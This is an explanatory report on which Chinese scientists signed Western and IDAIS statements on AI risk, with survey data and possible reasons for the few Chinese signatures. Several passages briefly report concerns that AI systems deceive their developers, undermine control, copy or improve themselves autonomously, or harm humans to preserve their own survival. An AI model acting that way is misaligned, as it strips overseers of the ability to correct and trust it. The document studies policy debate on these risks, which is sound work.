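Besides Zeng, at least five academics at mainland Chinese institutions signed one or more of the three statements: Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhan Xianyuan of Tsinghua University, Cai Hengjin of Wuhan University, and Zhang Jianyi of the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute. A few people from Chinese companies signed too. The true number is probably higher, because the pause letter and the superintelligence statement each have tens of thousands of signatures and the press has named only a few Chinese signers.

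These five work at institutions in mainland China, so they are Chinese signers in the narrowest sense. A wider count could include people at Hong Kong universities or scientists of Chinese origin who work abroad. The lists give each signer's job and employer but not their nationality or birthplace, so only the mainland and Hong Kong groups can be counted with any confidence. The mainland group is the best comparison for Zeng because its members live under the same government.

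### The pause letter

The South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others* quotes or names five signers in mainland China and Hong Kong. Chen Yongli founded Edgenesis, a start-up that works on connecting everyday devices to the internet. A signer surnamed Zhao came from another company, Tricorder. Alfonso Ngan was an associate dean of engineering at the University of Hong Kong. The other two were surnamed Zhang and Cai. Cai is probably Cai Hengjin, because he also signed the extinction statement.

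At least one of the five was an entrepreneur, and another worked in business. The headline calls the signers "AI experts", which overstates the expertise of some of them. Ngan spoke mostly as a university administrator. He said his university would ask students not to use ChatGPT for one semester while it decided on a policy, and that this was not a permanent ban.

The five had different worries. Cai thought people had only "a couple of years" before AI grew beyond their imagination. He wanted to use the time to coach it to be good, an idea similar to Zeng's. Zhang was concerned about job losses and wanted better coordination between big companies, but said he did not agree with everything in the letter. Zhao objected to people letting ChatGPT grade research papers.

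Five is a minimum. The newspaper wrote that "many other Chinese signatories" shared Cai's concerns, without giving a number.

### The extinction statement

The other two Chinese experts in TechNode's early count were Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhan Xianyuan. They and Zeng made up less than 1% of the more than 370 signatories. Zhang, a former president of the internet company Baidu, was the founding dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research. Zhan was an assistant professor at Tsinghua.

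By October 2024 the Center for AI Safety's list had at least seven signers from mainland organisations. The four additions were Zhang Jianyi; Cai Hengjin, also deputy director of a committee of the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence; Qin Hongwei, a research director at the AI company SenseTime; and Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI.

Two more people might belong in the mainland group. Zhang Hongyi was a research scientist at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, but his entry gives no location and ByteDance has offices in several countries. Alvin Wang Graylin was China president of HTC, a Taiwanese electronics company, and signed as a public figure rather than as an AI scientist.

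The same list has three signers at Hong Kong universities. Bryan Druzin taught law at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, and Nathaniel Sharadin and Ahti-Veikko Pietarinen were philosophers at two other universities in the city, so a count of computer scientists would leave out all three.

Counting people of Chinese origin abroad would raise the total considerably, but it would mean guessing their origins from their names. Dawn Song of Berkeley is sixth on the list, and Diyi Yang of Stanford and Weijie Su of the University of Pennsylvania are further down. Whatever their backgrounds, they signed as members of American universities, so their signatures are weak evidence of what scientists in China think.

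The October 2024 list did not include three prominent figures: Andrew Yao, Tsinghua governance scholar Xue Lan, and Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. All three had signed at least one dialogue statement by March 2024, so their absence does not mean they thought the risk was imaginary.

### The superintelligence statement

Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, the two confirmed Chinese signers of the third text, were among the just over 800 people who had signed it at launch, according to The Asia Business Daily. Yao has won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. The Future of Life Institute named him alongside Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Geoffrey Hinton. Zhang had already signed the extinction statement.

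The institute listed a "Peng Zhang" without naming his company. He may be Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu, one of China's leading developers of large models. If so, he has endorsed a ban on a technology that his competitors openly pursue.

He is probably the same man. Zhipu's Zhang Peng had signed the dialogue statement in Beijing in March 2024, which also proposed prohibitions. The Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories* page lists his colleague Tang Jie, a founder of Zhipu, among the first signers of that appeal in September 2025. The Future of Life Institute was also picking out notable executives, so it is more likely to have chosen the head of a major Chinese developer than an obscure namesake.

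His public remarks that autumn are consistent with his having signed, but they don't prove that he did. According to Reuters' *Partial superintelligence by 2030?* (2025), he said three weeks before the launch that superintelligence might be available by 2030 but would probably surpass humans only in some respects. Someone who expected this could support a prohibition on much stronger systems without expecting it to affect his company's products for years.

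But Zhang is one of the most common surnames in China, and Peng is a common given name. Without an employer beside the name or a remark from Zhang Peng himself, the identification is probable but unconfirmed, so it is not sound evidence that the Chinese AI industry supports a prohibition.

### Why the raw counts mislead

The share of Chinese names on a list depends heavily on the date of the count. On launch day, the two confirmed Chinese signers of the superintelligence statement accounted for about one in 400 signatures. Within weeks the list had almost 65,000 signatures, and the same two people accounted for one in more than 30,000. The share fell because members of the public had joined a list that began with invited experts.

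A better denominator would be the number of Chinese scientists the organisers invited, or the number who knew about the statement and had time to consider it. Nobody has published either figure. Three names would mean something different if the Center for AI Safety had invited five people in China than if it had invited 500.

Signatures added later make comparisons even harder. The number of known mainland signers of the extinction statement rose from three to at least seven, but a signer's position on the list does not show when they signed. Zhang Jianyi was nineteenth in October 2024, only four places below Zeng, but TechNode had not mentioned him at the launch. Either TechNode overlooked him or he signed later and the organisers placed him near the top.

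Romanised names can make one person look like two. Zhang Ya-Qin also appears as Ya-Qin Zhang and Zhang Yaqin, and Tang Jie as Jie Tang. They can also make two people look like one, because different Chinese characters often have the same Latin spelling. Printing the names in Chinese characters would remove much of the ambiguity. The organisers of the International Dialogues do this for many of their signers, but the Center for AI Safety's list does not include the characters.

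Counting signatories also gives a Turing Award winner the same weight as an assistant professor. The Chinese group is small but includes some very influential people. According to MIRI, Yao, Zeng and Xue Lan are among the leaders of CnAISDA, China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described its creation as a significant victory for a group of Chinese "policy entrepreneurs" who had long warned of catastrophic risk, but was less sure how much influence the new body would have in China.

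That makes the short lists more significant, but their signers may still not be representative, since a few senior scientists can shape an institution without most of their colleagues agreeing with them.

### The statements from closed meetings

Senior Chinese scientists are much easier to find on the statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Bengio, Yao, Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin convened the first dialogue in October 2023, and there have been five so far. Participants can argue over the wording, unlike the signers of an open-list statement.

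The first meeting, held near Oxford, produced a more specific warning than the extinction statement. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) says AI may pose an existential risk "in the coming decades" and future systems may escape human control altogether. Under its proposals, governments would require registration of models above a capability threshold and independent audits of their developers. A system that crossed certain "red lines" would have to be shut down immediately, including every copy. Developers would have to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety.

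Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zhang Hongjiang and Zeng were four of the 19 people who signed the Oxford text. Tsinghua University reported that only some of the participants signed, so attending is not evidence that someone signed.

Participants in the Beijing meeting of March 2024 drew up a list of red lines. They wanted to prohibit AI systems that can replicate or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, help build weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks. Silicon UK quotes the rule on self-improvement, under which no system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". This is narrower than a prohibition on superintelligence because it allows supervised self-improvement, but it would forbid autonomous self-improvement, one of the most commonly discussed routes to superintelligence.

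In Beijing, signers from mainland China outnumbered all the others. Besides Zeng, Yao, Xue Lan and the two Zhangs from Oxford, they included Huang Tiejun and Wang Zhongyuan, the chairman and director of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Zhang Peng of Zhipu and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, also signed, as did the former diplomat Fu Ying, who is not a scientist. The full list is in International Dialogues on AI Safety's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

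In Venice that September, the signers called AI safety a "global public good". They wanted states to agree on how to respond to an AI emergency, developers to give stronger safety guarantees, and funders to pay for research on how to verify safety claims. Zeng, Yao, Xue Lan and Tang Jie signed, along with several younger researchers from Peking University and laboratories in Shanghai.

Zhang Ya-Qin probably signed in Venice too. The organisers name him among the scientists who met there, and Futurism mentions him in its account of the people behind the letter, but he is not on the organisers' list of signatories.

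The Shanghai text of July 2025 deals with AI systems that deceive their developers. Its signers argued that some existing systems already show the ability and tendency to undermine attempts to control them. They asked for mandatory safety evaluations, monitoring before and after release, and internationally verifiable red lines. Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a review of that month's World AI Conference, calls the text the "Shanghai Consensus".

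Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan and Fu Ying signed it, as did Wei Kai and Hu Naying of the state-run China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. Zeng did not sign, and neither did Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, who attended. The organisers do not explain why. Zeng may not have been there, and nothing in his other statements suggests that he had changed his mind.

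The fifth meeting took place at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) includes the full text of its declaration. The declaration is mainly about criminals, terrorists and other non-state groups using AI for cyberattacks or to design pathogens. It predicts that groups with few resources will gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year. It mentions loss of control only as a later danger.

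The London signers wanted governments and developers to set thresholds for dangerous cyber capabilities. A model that crossed one would be tested before release, and its developer might have to delay making it widely available. They wanted a legal agreement to back this up, rather than voluntary promises alone. The delay resembles the pause letter's request, but it applies to releasing a finished model rather than to training.

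Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed the IDAIS London Declaration, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Whether Zeng signed is unconfirmed.

| Meeting | Main requests | Signers from mainland China | Zeng |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Model registration, outside audits, a third of research budgets for safety | 4 of 19 | Signed |
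| Beijing, March 2024 | Prohibitions on specific dangerous capabilities | 13 of 24 | Signed |
| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency agreements, safety guarantees, research on verification | 11 of 31, or 12 of 32 with Zhang Ya-Qin | Signed |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Mandatory evaluations, verifiable red lines, systems that are safe by design | 15 of 32 | Did not sign |
| London, April 2026 | Defences against AI-enabled cyber and biological attacks | At least 2 | Unconfirmed |

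Counting Zhang Ya-Qin once, twenty-four people from mainland China other than Zeng signed at least one of the first four texts. Some are executives, investors or policy experts. Only three of them, Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Brian Tse, have a confirmed signature on any of the three open-list statements. Zhang Peng would be a fourth if his signature were confirmed.

At least 20 people who put their names to warnings about catastrophic AI risk are not confirmed signers of the Western open letters on the subject, though a few may be among the tens of thousands of unexamined names. This is the best evidence that the open lists understate concern among senior Chinese experts.

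Chinese scientists made up a large share of the signers at the dialogues, including 13 of the 24 in Beijing, but this does not show how widespread the concern is among China's AI researchers. The organisers chose whom to invite, and two of the four founders are from Tsinghua.

### The letters of 2026

Zeng signed at least one more international appeal in 2026. On 27 March The Elders, a group of former national leaders and other public figures, published a declaration asking governments to regulate AI urgently. Zeng is the only one of its 16 signatories from a Chinese institution. He listed his posts at the Academy and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Bengio and Russell also signed, as did former leaders of Colombia, Norway, New Zealand, Mongolia and Ireland.

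The declaration covers military AI, human rights and the environmental cost of data centres. It rejects the arguments that AI develops too fast for governments to regulate, that companies will regulate themselves, and that geopolitical competition matters more than public safety. It does not call for a pause or mention superintelligence, and it accepts that AI is here to stay. Zeng's signature is therefore good evidence only that he wanted stronger regulation in 2026.

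No Chinese researcher is confirmed to have signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, another 2026 appeal. Many of the organisations that endorsed it are American, including the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and several religious groups. This suggests that the campaign was aimed mainly at the United States, so a lack of Chinese names would not be surprising. A July 2026 letter came from employees of AI companies, so the absence of university scientists from it would not be significant.

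## Why did so few Chinese scientists sign?

The best-supported reason why so few Chinese researchers signed the pause letter is that many wanted strict rules for AI but thought a pause was the wrong remedy or would not work. This explains much less about the extinction statement, which did not call for a pause but still attracted few Chinese signatories. Its organisers probably reached few people in China, and some of those they did reach may have been wary of joining a foreign appeal. The evidence for both explanations is indirect, because hardly any Chinese scientists have publicly explained why they did not sign.

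The shortage of Chinese names is striking because so many AI researchers come from China. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) reports that 26% of the world's top AI researchers came from China in 2022. Only three of the first 370 names on the extinction statement were Chinese. Some of the researchers counted in the 26% may work abroad, but even half that share would have meant more than 40 names.

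### The survey of April 2023

The best direct evidence is an anonymous online survey about the pause letter. Two centres that Zeng directed, the Center for Long-term AI and the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, ran it in the week after the letter came out. By 4 April 2023, 566 people from most of China's provinces had answered, including academics, people in industry and members of the public. The centres published percentages, which are easy to convert into the number of people who gave each answer.

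| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | 27.39% | 155 |
| Pause all research on large models for six months | 5.65% | 32 |
| Do not pause | 30.57% | 173 |
| A pause would not be effective | 29.51% | 167 |
| No answer reported | 6.88% | 39 |

Supporters of either pause made up 33.04% of respondents, slightly more than outright opponents. Nearly as many thought a pause would achieve nothing.

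Respondents agreed much more about regulation. Of all respondents, 90.81% said frameworks for ethics, safety and governance should be mandatory for every large model used in social services, as did 82.66% of those who opposed the pause. Most also expected further work on large models to be good for society (86.04%) and for them personally (84.1%).

People who worked on AI were slightly less supportive of a pause than others. More than 24% of them backed the pause in the letter, and more than 27% backed one of the two pauses. Support was higher in psychology and cognitive science, in health care, biology and neuroscience, and in the humanities and social sciences. Opposition was highest among people working on large models, at 45.71%, but 81.43% of that group wanted mandatory frameworks, compared with 93.22% of other AI researchers and every respondent from psychology and cognitive science.

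Respondents could also give reasons. Supporters of a pause worried about models that nobody could explain or control, misuse, unemployment and, in some cases, AI enslaving or destroying humanity. Opponents and doubters thought the benefits outweighed the drawbacks, governance could keep up without a pause, nobody would really stop, or people overrated large models. Some called the proposal "just a show". Zeng's team does not list competition with the United States or suspicion of the letter's organisers among the main reasons for refusing.

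### How reliable is the survey?

Zeng had signed the letter that his survey asked about. The published account does not explain how respondents found the survey. If it spread through his centres, the results probably overstate support for a pause, because his contacts were more likely than most people to share his concerns. Even so, his team reported that most respondents did not support the letter's pause, a result that went against the position he had signed.

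Some of the figures are also unclear or wrong. The four reported answers add up to 93.12%, and the team does not say what the other 39 people chose. The team also says that 0.15% of participants commented that large models are dangerous as a tool of competition between nations, but 0.15% of 566 participants is less than one person.

More importantly, Zeng's team describes the 45.71% in two different ways. In one place it is the share of the pause's opponents who worked on large models, and in another it is the share of people working on large models who opposed the pause. The second version fits the numbers better. There were 173 opponents, and no whole number of people is 45.71% of 173 (79 people would be 45.66% and 80 would be 46.24%). But if 70 respondents worked on large models, 32 of them would be 45.71%, and 57 would be 81.43%, the share given for those who wanted mandatory frameworks.

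Seventy people are too few to represent an industry reliably. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, and this sample was not random. Other groups may have been smaller. Among respondents from psychology and cognitive science, 23.52% expected large models to harm society, which could mean four people out of 17. The overall split is therefore more informative than the comparison between fields.

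A later survey found similar support for a pause. *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* (Corvino and Li, 2024) polled 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking University in April 2024. Of these, 35.16% supported a worldwide pause of at least six months on developing large-scale AI systems, and 43.29% opposed it. Students could not answer that a pause would not work, so some doubters probably chose to oppose it or stay neutral. The respondents were also students at two elite universities, not working scientists.

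Both surveys suggest that far more people in China sympathised with a pause than signed the letter calling for one. The same gap exists elsewhere. Corvino and Li cite a YouGov poll in which 58–61% of Americans supported a pause, depending on the wording, yet the letter has only 31,810 signatures worldwide. Ticking a box in an anonymous survey is easier than putting one's name and employer on a public list. Americans were more favourable to a pause, which explains part of the difference between the two countries, but a quarter of Chinese AI researchers would still be a very large pool of potential signers.

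### What each explanation predicts

At least seven explanations are plausible, and they predict different patterns of signatures across the statements. For example, someone who doubts that a pause would work has a reason to avoid the pause letter, but that doubt is no reason to avoid a sentence about extinction. Someone who does not believe the danger is real would avoid all the texts, including the dialogue statements, which senior Chinese experts signed in much larger numbers. The table shows how many Chinese signatures each explanation would predict if it were the only cause.

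| Explanation | Pause letter | Extinction statement | Superintelligence statement | Dialogue statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They do not believe in the danger | Few | Few | Few | Few |
| They doubt that a pause would work | Few | Many | Few | Many |
| They want China to catch up | Few | Many | Many | Many |
| They distrust Western initiatives | Few | Few | Few | Many, if Chinese scientists help lead them |
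| The organisers did not reach them | Few | Few | Few | Many |
| They prefer texts they can help write | Few | Few | Few | Many |
| They fear political trouble | Few | Some | Few | Many, if officials tolerate the meetings |
| What happened | Few | Few | Few | Many |

Distrust, weak outreach and a preference for joint drafting fit the pattern best. But the pattern alone cannot show why so few signed, because scientists may have had several reasons, and different ones for each text.

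### Disagreement about the risk

Some Chinese researchers did not sign because they saw nothing to warn about. In Zeng's survey, some respondents wrote that neither current nor future AI could have abilities beyond human imagination, and that the concerns were meaningless. Corvino and Li found that only 17.32% of students thought AI could threaten the human race, while 63.71% disagreed. They also cite another Center for Long-term AI survey, published in May 2023, in which 76% of students and scholars in AI-related fields thought "strong AI", at or above human level, was achievable, though most did not expect it before 2050.

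Doubts about large models were still common in 2025. Fu (2025), in *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism*, quotes Mei Hong, a former president of the China Computer Federation, who complained that people exaggerate isolated successes into general promises. Song-Chun Zhu, who directs a state-backed programme to develop AGI, called the field exciting on the surface but chaotic in substance. Fu describes this scepticism as the prevailing consensus, but the survey behind that claim dates from March 2023, before the first Chinese chatbot came out, so it is poor evidence of what most experts thought two years later. Scepticism about large models also doesn't rule out signing, since Zeng signed and believes they understand nothing.

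Several of China's best-known AI scientists clearly believe in the danger. At the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai, Andrew Yao said of machines more powerful than humans that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, quote the speech to show that he makes such claims in China as well as abroad. In a 2020 article, Fang Binxing of Guangzhou University warned that AI systems might harm humans to defend their own "right to survive".

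Wasil and Durgin, who quote Fang, say that an "influential minority" of Chinese scholars is concerned about existential risk. They searched only for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so their collection shows that the concern exists but not how common it is.

Some scientists may also have changed their minds after the first two statements. Singer and colleagues date a noticeable rise in Chinese research on AI safety, including catastrophic risks, to around 2023. They think the extinction statement and the British government's AI summit that November helped make the subject respectable in China. If they are right, some of the experts who signed dialogue statements in 2024 and 2025 might not have been ready to sign anything in March 2023.

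By late 2026 disbelief was a much weaker explanation, at least for senior figures. At a Hong Kong forum that December, Chinese experts discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little human involvement. Panellists agreed that the industry was already dealing with it, according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, which relays the South China Morning Post. Xue Lan warned that companies might not know in advance when a model would cross the limits set for it.

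Superintelligence may be an exception. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes Chinese AI companies as "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning that they take human-level AI seriously but not a system far beyond it. This is the blogger's impression, not a survey result. If it is accurate, employees of those companies would see little point in signing a statement against superintelligence.

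### Doubt that a pause would work

The survey is the strongest evidence for this explanation. In it, 167 people thought a pause would be ineffective, more than the 155 who wanted the pause proposed in the letter. Those 167 and the people who opposed a pause outright made up 60% of respondents, yet most respondents still wanted binding rules.

Zeng and the signer surnamed Zhang whom the South China Morning Post quoted both had doubts of this kind but signed anyway, treating the pause as a way to get companies to prepare or coordinate. A scientist who took the call for a pause literally had more reason not to sign.

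Another signer, Huang Tiejun of Peking University, later seemed to prefer a different approach. According to Logogram, he signed the pause letter, which makes him the sixth mainland academic besides Zeng known to have signed one of the three statements. In a mid-2025 interview he said that people should build stronger shields rather than blunt a spear because it is too sharp, meaning that they should speed up work on defences rather than slow down work on AI. He did not disown the letter and even credited it with delaying GPT-5, though Logogram finds this implausible because OpenAI had released several other major models in the meantime.

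Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory has a similar view of the remedy. He argues that safety and capability should advance at the same rate, and calls this the "AI-45° Law" after the line it would make on a graph. A developer could follow the rule by slowing down until safety research caught up, but Zhou emphasizes doing more safety research. He is not known to have signed any of the three statements.

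Two speakers at the Hong Kong forum expressed the same preference. Gao Wen, the director of the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and a member of a national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount". He would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, pointed to civil aviation, where strict safety rules have not stopped innovation, and called for mandatory reporting of AI incidents. Both accepted tight rules for some AI systems but rejected a general slowdown.

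This explanation has therefore held up better than the idea that Chinese scientists didn't believe in the danger, but it doesn't account for the extinction statement. Gao or Gong could have endorsed that sentence without giving up any of these views, and so could most of the people who told Zeng's team that a pause would fail. There must be another reason so few Chinese scientists signed it.

### The wish to catch up with GPT-4

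Several executives of Chinese companies rejected the pause letter on 30 March 2023, the day after its publication, at the Boao Forum, an annual conference of political and business leaders in southern China. Du Lan, a senior vice-president of the speech-technology company iFlytek, said "we are not willing to see a stop or slowdown" of technology related to GPT-4. She thought nobody could halt the technology once it had advanced, but she wanted AI to be safe and controllable. Shen Dou, an executive vice-president of Baidu, said Chinese companies should act as soon as possible instead of thinking too much.

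Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security company 360, went further on social media the same day. According to China Daily, he argued that failing to develop the technology was the greatest insecurity. He estimated that Chinese companies were about two years behind GPT-4 and concluded that it was too early for them to worry about the risks. Justin Yifu Lin, an economist at Peking University, also told people at Boao to embrace the technology instead of worrying about it.

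The timing made a pause especially unwelcome. Baidu had just launched Ernie Bot, one of China's first competitors to ChatGPT. Alibaba, iFlytek and NetEase were developing similar models, and the investor Kai-Fu Lee and Wang Huiwen, a co-founder of the delivery company Meituan, were starting companies to do the same.

But the catch-up argument is logically flawed, because the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to pause work only on systems more powerful than GPT-4. If Chinese companies were two years behind, they could have kept working during the six months that their American rivals paused. In its FAQs, the institute said that its request affected a "very small pool of actors", and it answered American worries about competitors by saying that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. A Chinese developer who wanted to close the gap had good reason to support the letter.

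The executives may have understood the proposed pause more broadly, since Du spoke of stopping the technology in general, not just training runs above a threshold. They may also have expected a temporary pause in the United States to lead to permanent rules everywhere, or talk of danger to discourage investors and officials in China. They did not say so, so these are guesses.

These were business leaders and an economist, not AI researchers. Their remarks are good evidence of why a company's employees might have hesitated to sign, but a professor had more freedom. People can also want to catch up while being seriously concerned about risk. *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* (Bit Wise, 2024) translates a public discussion held in Beijing in March 2024, in which Zhang Hongjiang urged Chinese researchers to move from following others to leading. He also suggested spending 10% or 15% of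 AI research budgets on safety because the technology "may also lead to human extinction". Five months earlier he had signed the Oxford dialogue statement, which asked developers to spend at least a third.

Zhou Hongyi's version of the argument is now out of date. Singer and colleagues judge that DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025 showed that China's most advanced models could compete internationally, and they note that the leadership has since put more emphasis on AI as a source of economic growth. A pause on the most powerful systems would not have slowed Chinese developers in 2023, but it could now. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Companies with such plans have more reason to oppose a pause than they did when the letter came out.

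### Distrust of a Western initiative

Most of the evidence for distrust is from 2026. That September, Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, called on leading laboratories to slow down. He also wanted the United States to keep its technological lead over China and maintain strict controls on exports of advanced chips. Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry, rejected the call and warned that fearmongering and confrontation would obstruct global governance of AI. Vesti's Bulgarian article *Китай отговори* ("China responded", 2026) relays his remarks from Bloomberg.

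*US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published in Global Times, reported that Chinese experts thought both sides of the American debate aimed to contain China and preserve American dominance. It is hard to tell how many scientists share this view. Gong Ke expressed a milder version at the Hong Kong forum, saying that evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI, not powerful figures with vested interests.

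They have an obvious reason to be suspicious of Amodei's proposal, since he paired a call for restraint with measures against Chinese competitors. The pause letter, by contrast, applied to laboratories in every country and did not mention export controls. Still, some of its best-known supporters ran technology companies, and a Chinese reader could reasonably have wondered whom a pause would benefit. Corvino and Li mention a similar suspicion outside China, where some observers thought Western warnings of AI disaster might be an attempt to hold back developing countries.

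There is little sign of this distrust among scientists in 2023. The main reasons that Zeng's team collected do not include it, and the executives at Boao did not mention it in the remarks China Daily reported. A year later, 60.7% of the students in the second survey disagreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States. Distrust may well have kept some scientists from signing, but it seems to have grown since the first two statements, so it would be a mistake to assume that the arguments made in 2026 explain decisions made in 2023.

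### Weak outreach

The Future of Life Institute's page offers the pause letter in English, French, Arabic and Brazilian Portuguese, but not in Chinese, although China was the main competitor to the American laboratories the letter was about. This suggests that the organisers did not make a serious effort to gather signatures in China.

Language was probably a small obstacle. AI researchers read English papers for their work, and Bit Wise writes that several Chinese outlets quickly translate interviews with figures such as Sam Altman and Yoshua Bengio. News of the letter also travelled fast. Executives at Boao were discussing it within a day, and hundreds of people had answered Zeng's questionnaire within a week.

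Personal invitations probably mattered more. The organisers of the pause letter had asked its first signatories to sign, so researchers outside their circle were less likely to appear near the top, where journalists looked. Zeng had been in contact with the Future of Life Institute for years, but most Chinese professors had not, and they could easily ignore a web form from strangers. This would also help explain why the dialogue statements did better at attracting Chinese signatories, since their organisers included Chinese scientists who invited their own colleagues.

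The superintelligence statement offers a partial test of whether the lack of a Chinese translation was the main barrier. *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI*, a report by Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) from Fudan University in Shanghai, cites the statement at a web address ending in "zh", the standard code for Chinese. A Chinese page therefore seems to have existed by February 2026, when they recorded the number of signatures. If translation had been the main barrier, more Chinese scientists should have signed this statement than the others. Only two are confirmed to have signed, but nobody has published a count of the Chinese names among its more than 130,000 signatures, and the page may have appeared after the launch. The organisers' invitation lists would be better evidence than the existence of a translation.

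### A preference for closed meetings

According to the signatory lists, many senior Chinese experts signed dialogue statements but not the open ones. A preference for dialogue cannot fully explain why they did not sign the first two open statements, because the International Dialogues on AI Safety only began in October 2023. The Oxford text was not yet available as an alternative to the pause letter in March.

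Scientists and policy experts from China and the United States were already meeting in "Track II" dialogues, where they don't formally represent their governments. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) says these dialogues have continued quietly despite the tension between the two countries, and cover loss of control and cyberattacks as well as simpler matters such as agreeing on terminology. An expert who already took part in them might have seen a public petition as unnecessary or even unhelpful.

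Chinese academics also have other ways to influence policy. Singer and colleagues explain that professors often supply the leadership with policy ideas and advise senior officials directly. Xue Lan, for example, advises the State Council, China's cabinet. An open letter is most useful to people who need public attention to reach those in power, and Xue does not need it. This is an inference from his position, and he has not given it as a reason.

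The explanation is more convincing for October 2025. By then there had been four international dialogues and China had its own counterpart to the AI safety institutes. Anyone worried about superintelligence could work through these channels, where Chinese participants had a say in the wording. Yet Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, who had helped found the dialogues, signed the superintelligence statement, so they evidently did not see working through these channels as an alternative to signing.

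### Political caution

A Chinese scientist who signed a foreign appeal could not be sure how officials or an employer would react. If experts follow the leadership, as Logogram's author thinks, scientists should have been more cautious about signing calls to stop than general warnings, and less cautious as leaders began to speak about the same risks.

In early 2023 a pause was apparently still open to debate in China. On 3 April a state-run newspaper published an opinion article headlined *Press pause to ensure AI benefits humanity*. Scientists might have worried less about the idea than about signing a foreign organisation's letter, which also called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act.

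No Chinese scientist is known to have given fear as a reason for not signing, but anyone who was afraid to sign would probably have been afraid to say so. Anonymous surveys only partly avoid this problem. Corvino and Li caution that people under authoritarian rule may give the answers they think the state wants, and their respondents had to supply a WeChat account to receive payment. Zeng's questionnaire was anonymous, but his team listed only the main opinions and may have left out political worries that a few people raised.

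Warning about AI has since become much safer. According to Wasil and Durgin, a Chinese standards committee told AI providers in 2024 to be cautious with models that could deceive humans, copy themselves or modify themselves. Premier Li Qiang warned in 2026 that the world risked "losing control" of technologies such as AI, according to The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid losing control*. Xi Jinping spoke the same year of the need to "forestall loss of control", according to MIRI. In November *Qiushi*, the Party's theoretical journal, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, a China analyst cited by jacquesthibs, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative publication.

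A scientist could now defend signing something like the extinction statement by quoting the country's leaders, but defending a call for a pause would still be much harder. The *Qiushi* article included no request to slow down, and the Foreign Ministry had dismissed such a request two months earlier.

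## How did Chinese media report the signatures?

China's official press mostly treated the Western statements as reasonable warnings but rarely mentioned that any Chinese scientist had signed. Wenhui Daily is the only official newspaper known to have identified Zeng as a signatory. The Future of Life Institute wanted developers to stop, but most of the official Chinese articles ended by calling for regulation instead.

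### The pause letter in the official press

The warmest response was a China Daily opinion article, *Press pause to ensure AI benefits humanity*, published on 3 April 2023, five days after the letter's release. The newspaper wrote that it was time to press "a suspension button" for giant AI systems, and called this the only way to keep high-tech systems controllable. The letter proposed a pause so that laboratories could agree on safety rules, but did not present it as the only solution.

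China Daily reported the GPT-4 threshold correctly but shortened "at least six months" to six months and left out the call for a government moratorium. It also wrote that the letter stressed the need for a "security agreement", where the English text says "safety protocols". The writer probably worked from a Chinese translation, since *anquan* means both safety and security, and *xieyi* can mean an agreement or a protocol. The difference matters a little because a security agreement sounds like a treaty between states, while the letter called for technical rules for developers.

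The only signers mentioned in the article are Elon Musk and Stuart Russell. Chinese companies appear in a photo caption about their refusal to slow down. A reader could easily have concluded that foreigners wanted a pause and the Chinese did not, even though the newspaper sided with the foreigners.

A day earlier, CGTN, the state broadcaster's international channel, had published *AI experts disown Musk-backed GPT pause campaign citing their research* (2023), which relays a Reuters report on researchers who objected to how the letter used their work. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face said it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut said AI could worsen existential threats such as nuclear war without reaching human-level intelligence. CGTN also included replies from Max Tegmark and Dan Hendrycks.

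The first sentence of CGTN's article wrongly describes the demand as a pause in "further AI research", but the next paragraph gives the correct threshold and length. The article quotes no Chinese person on either side. The page links to a separate CGTN report on the call for a pause itself, so the channel covered the call as well as its critics.

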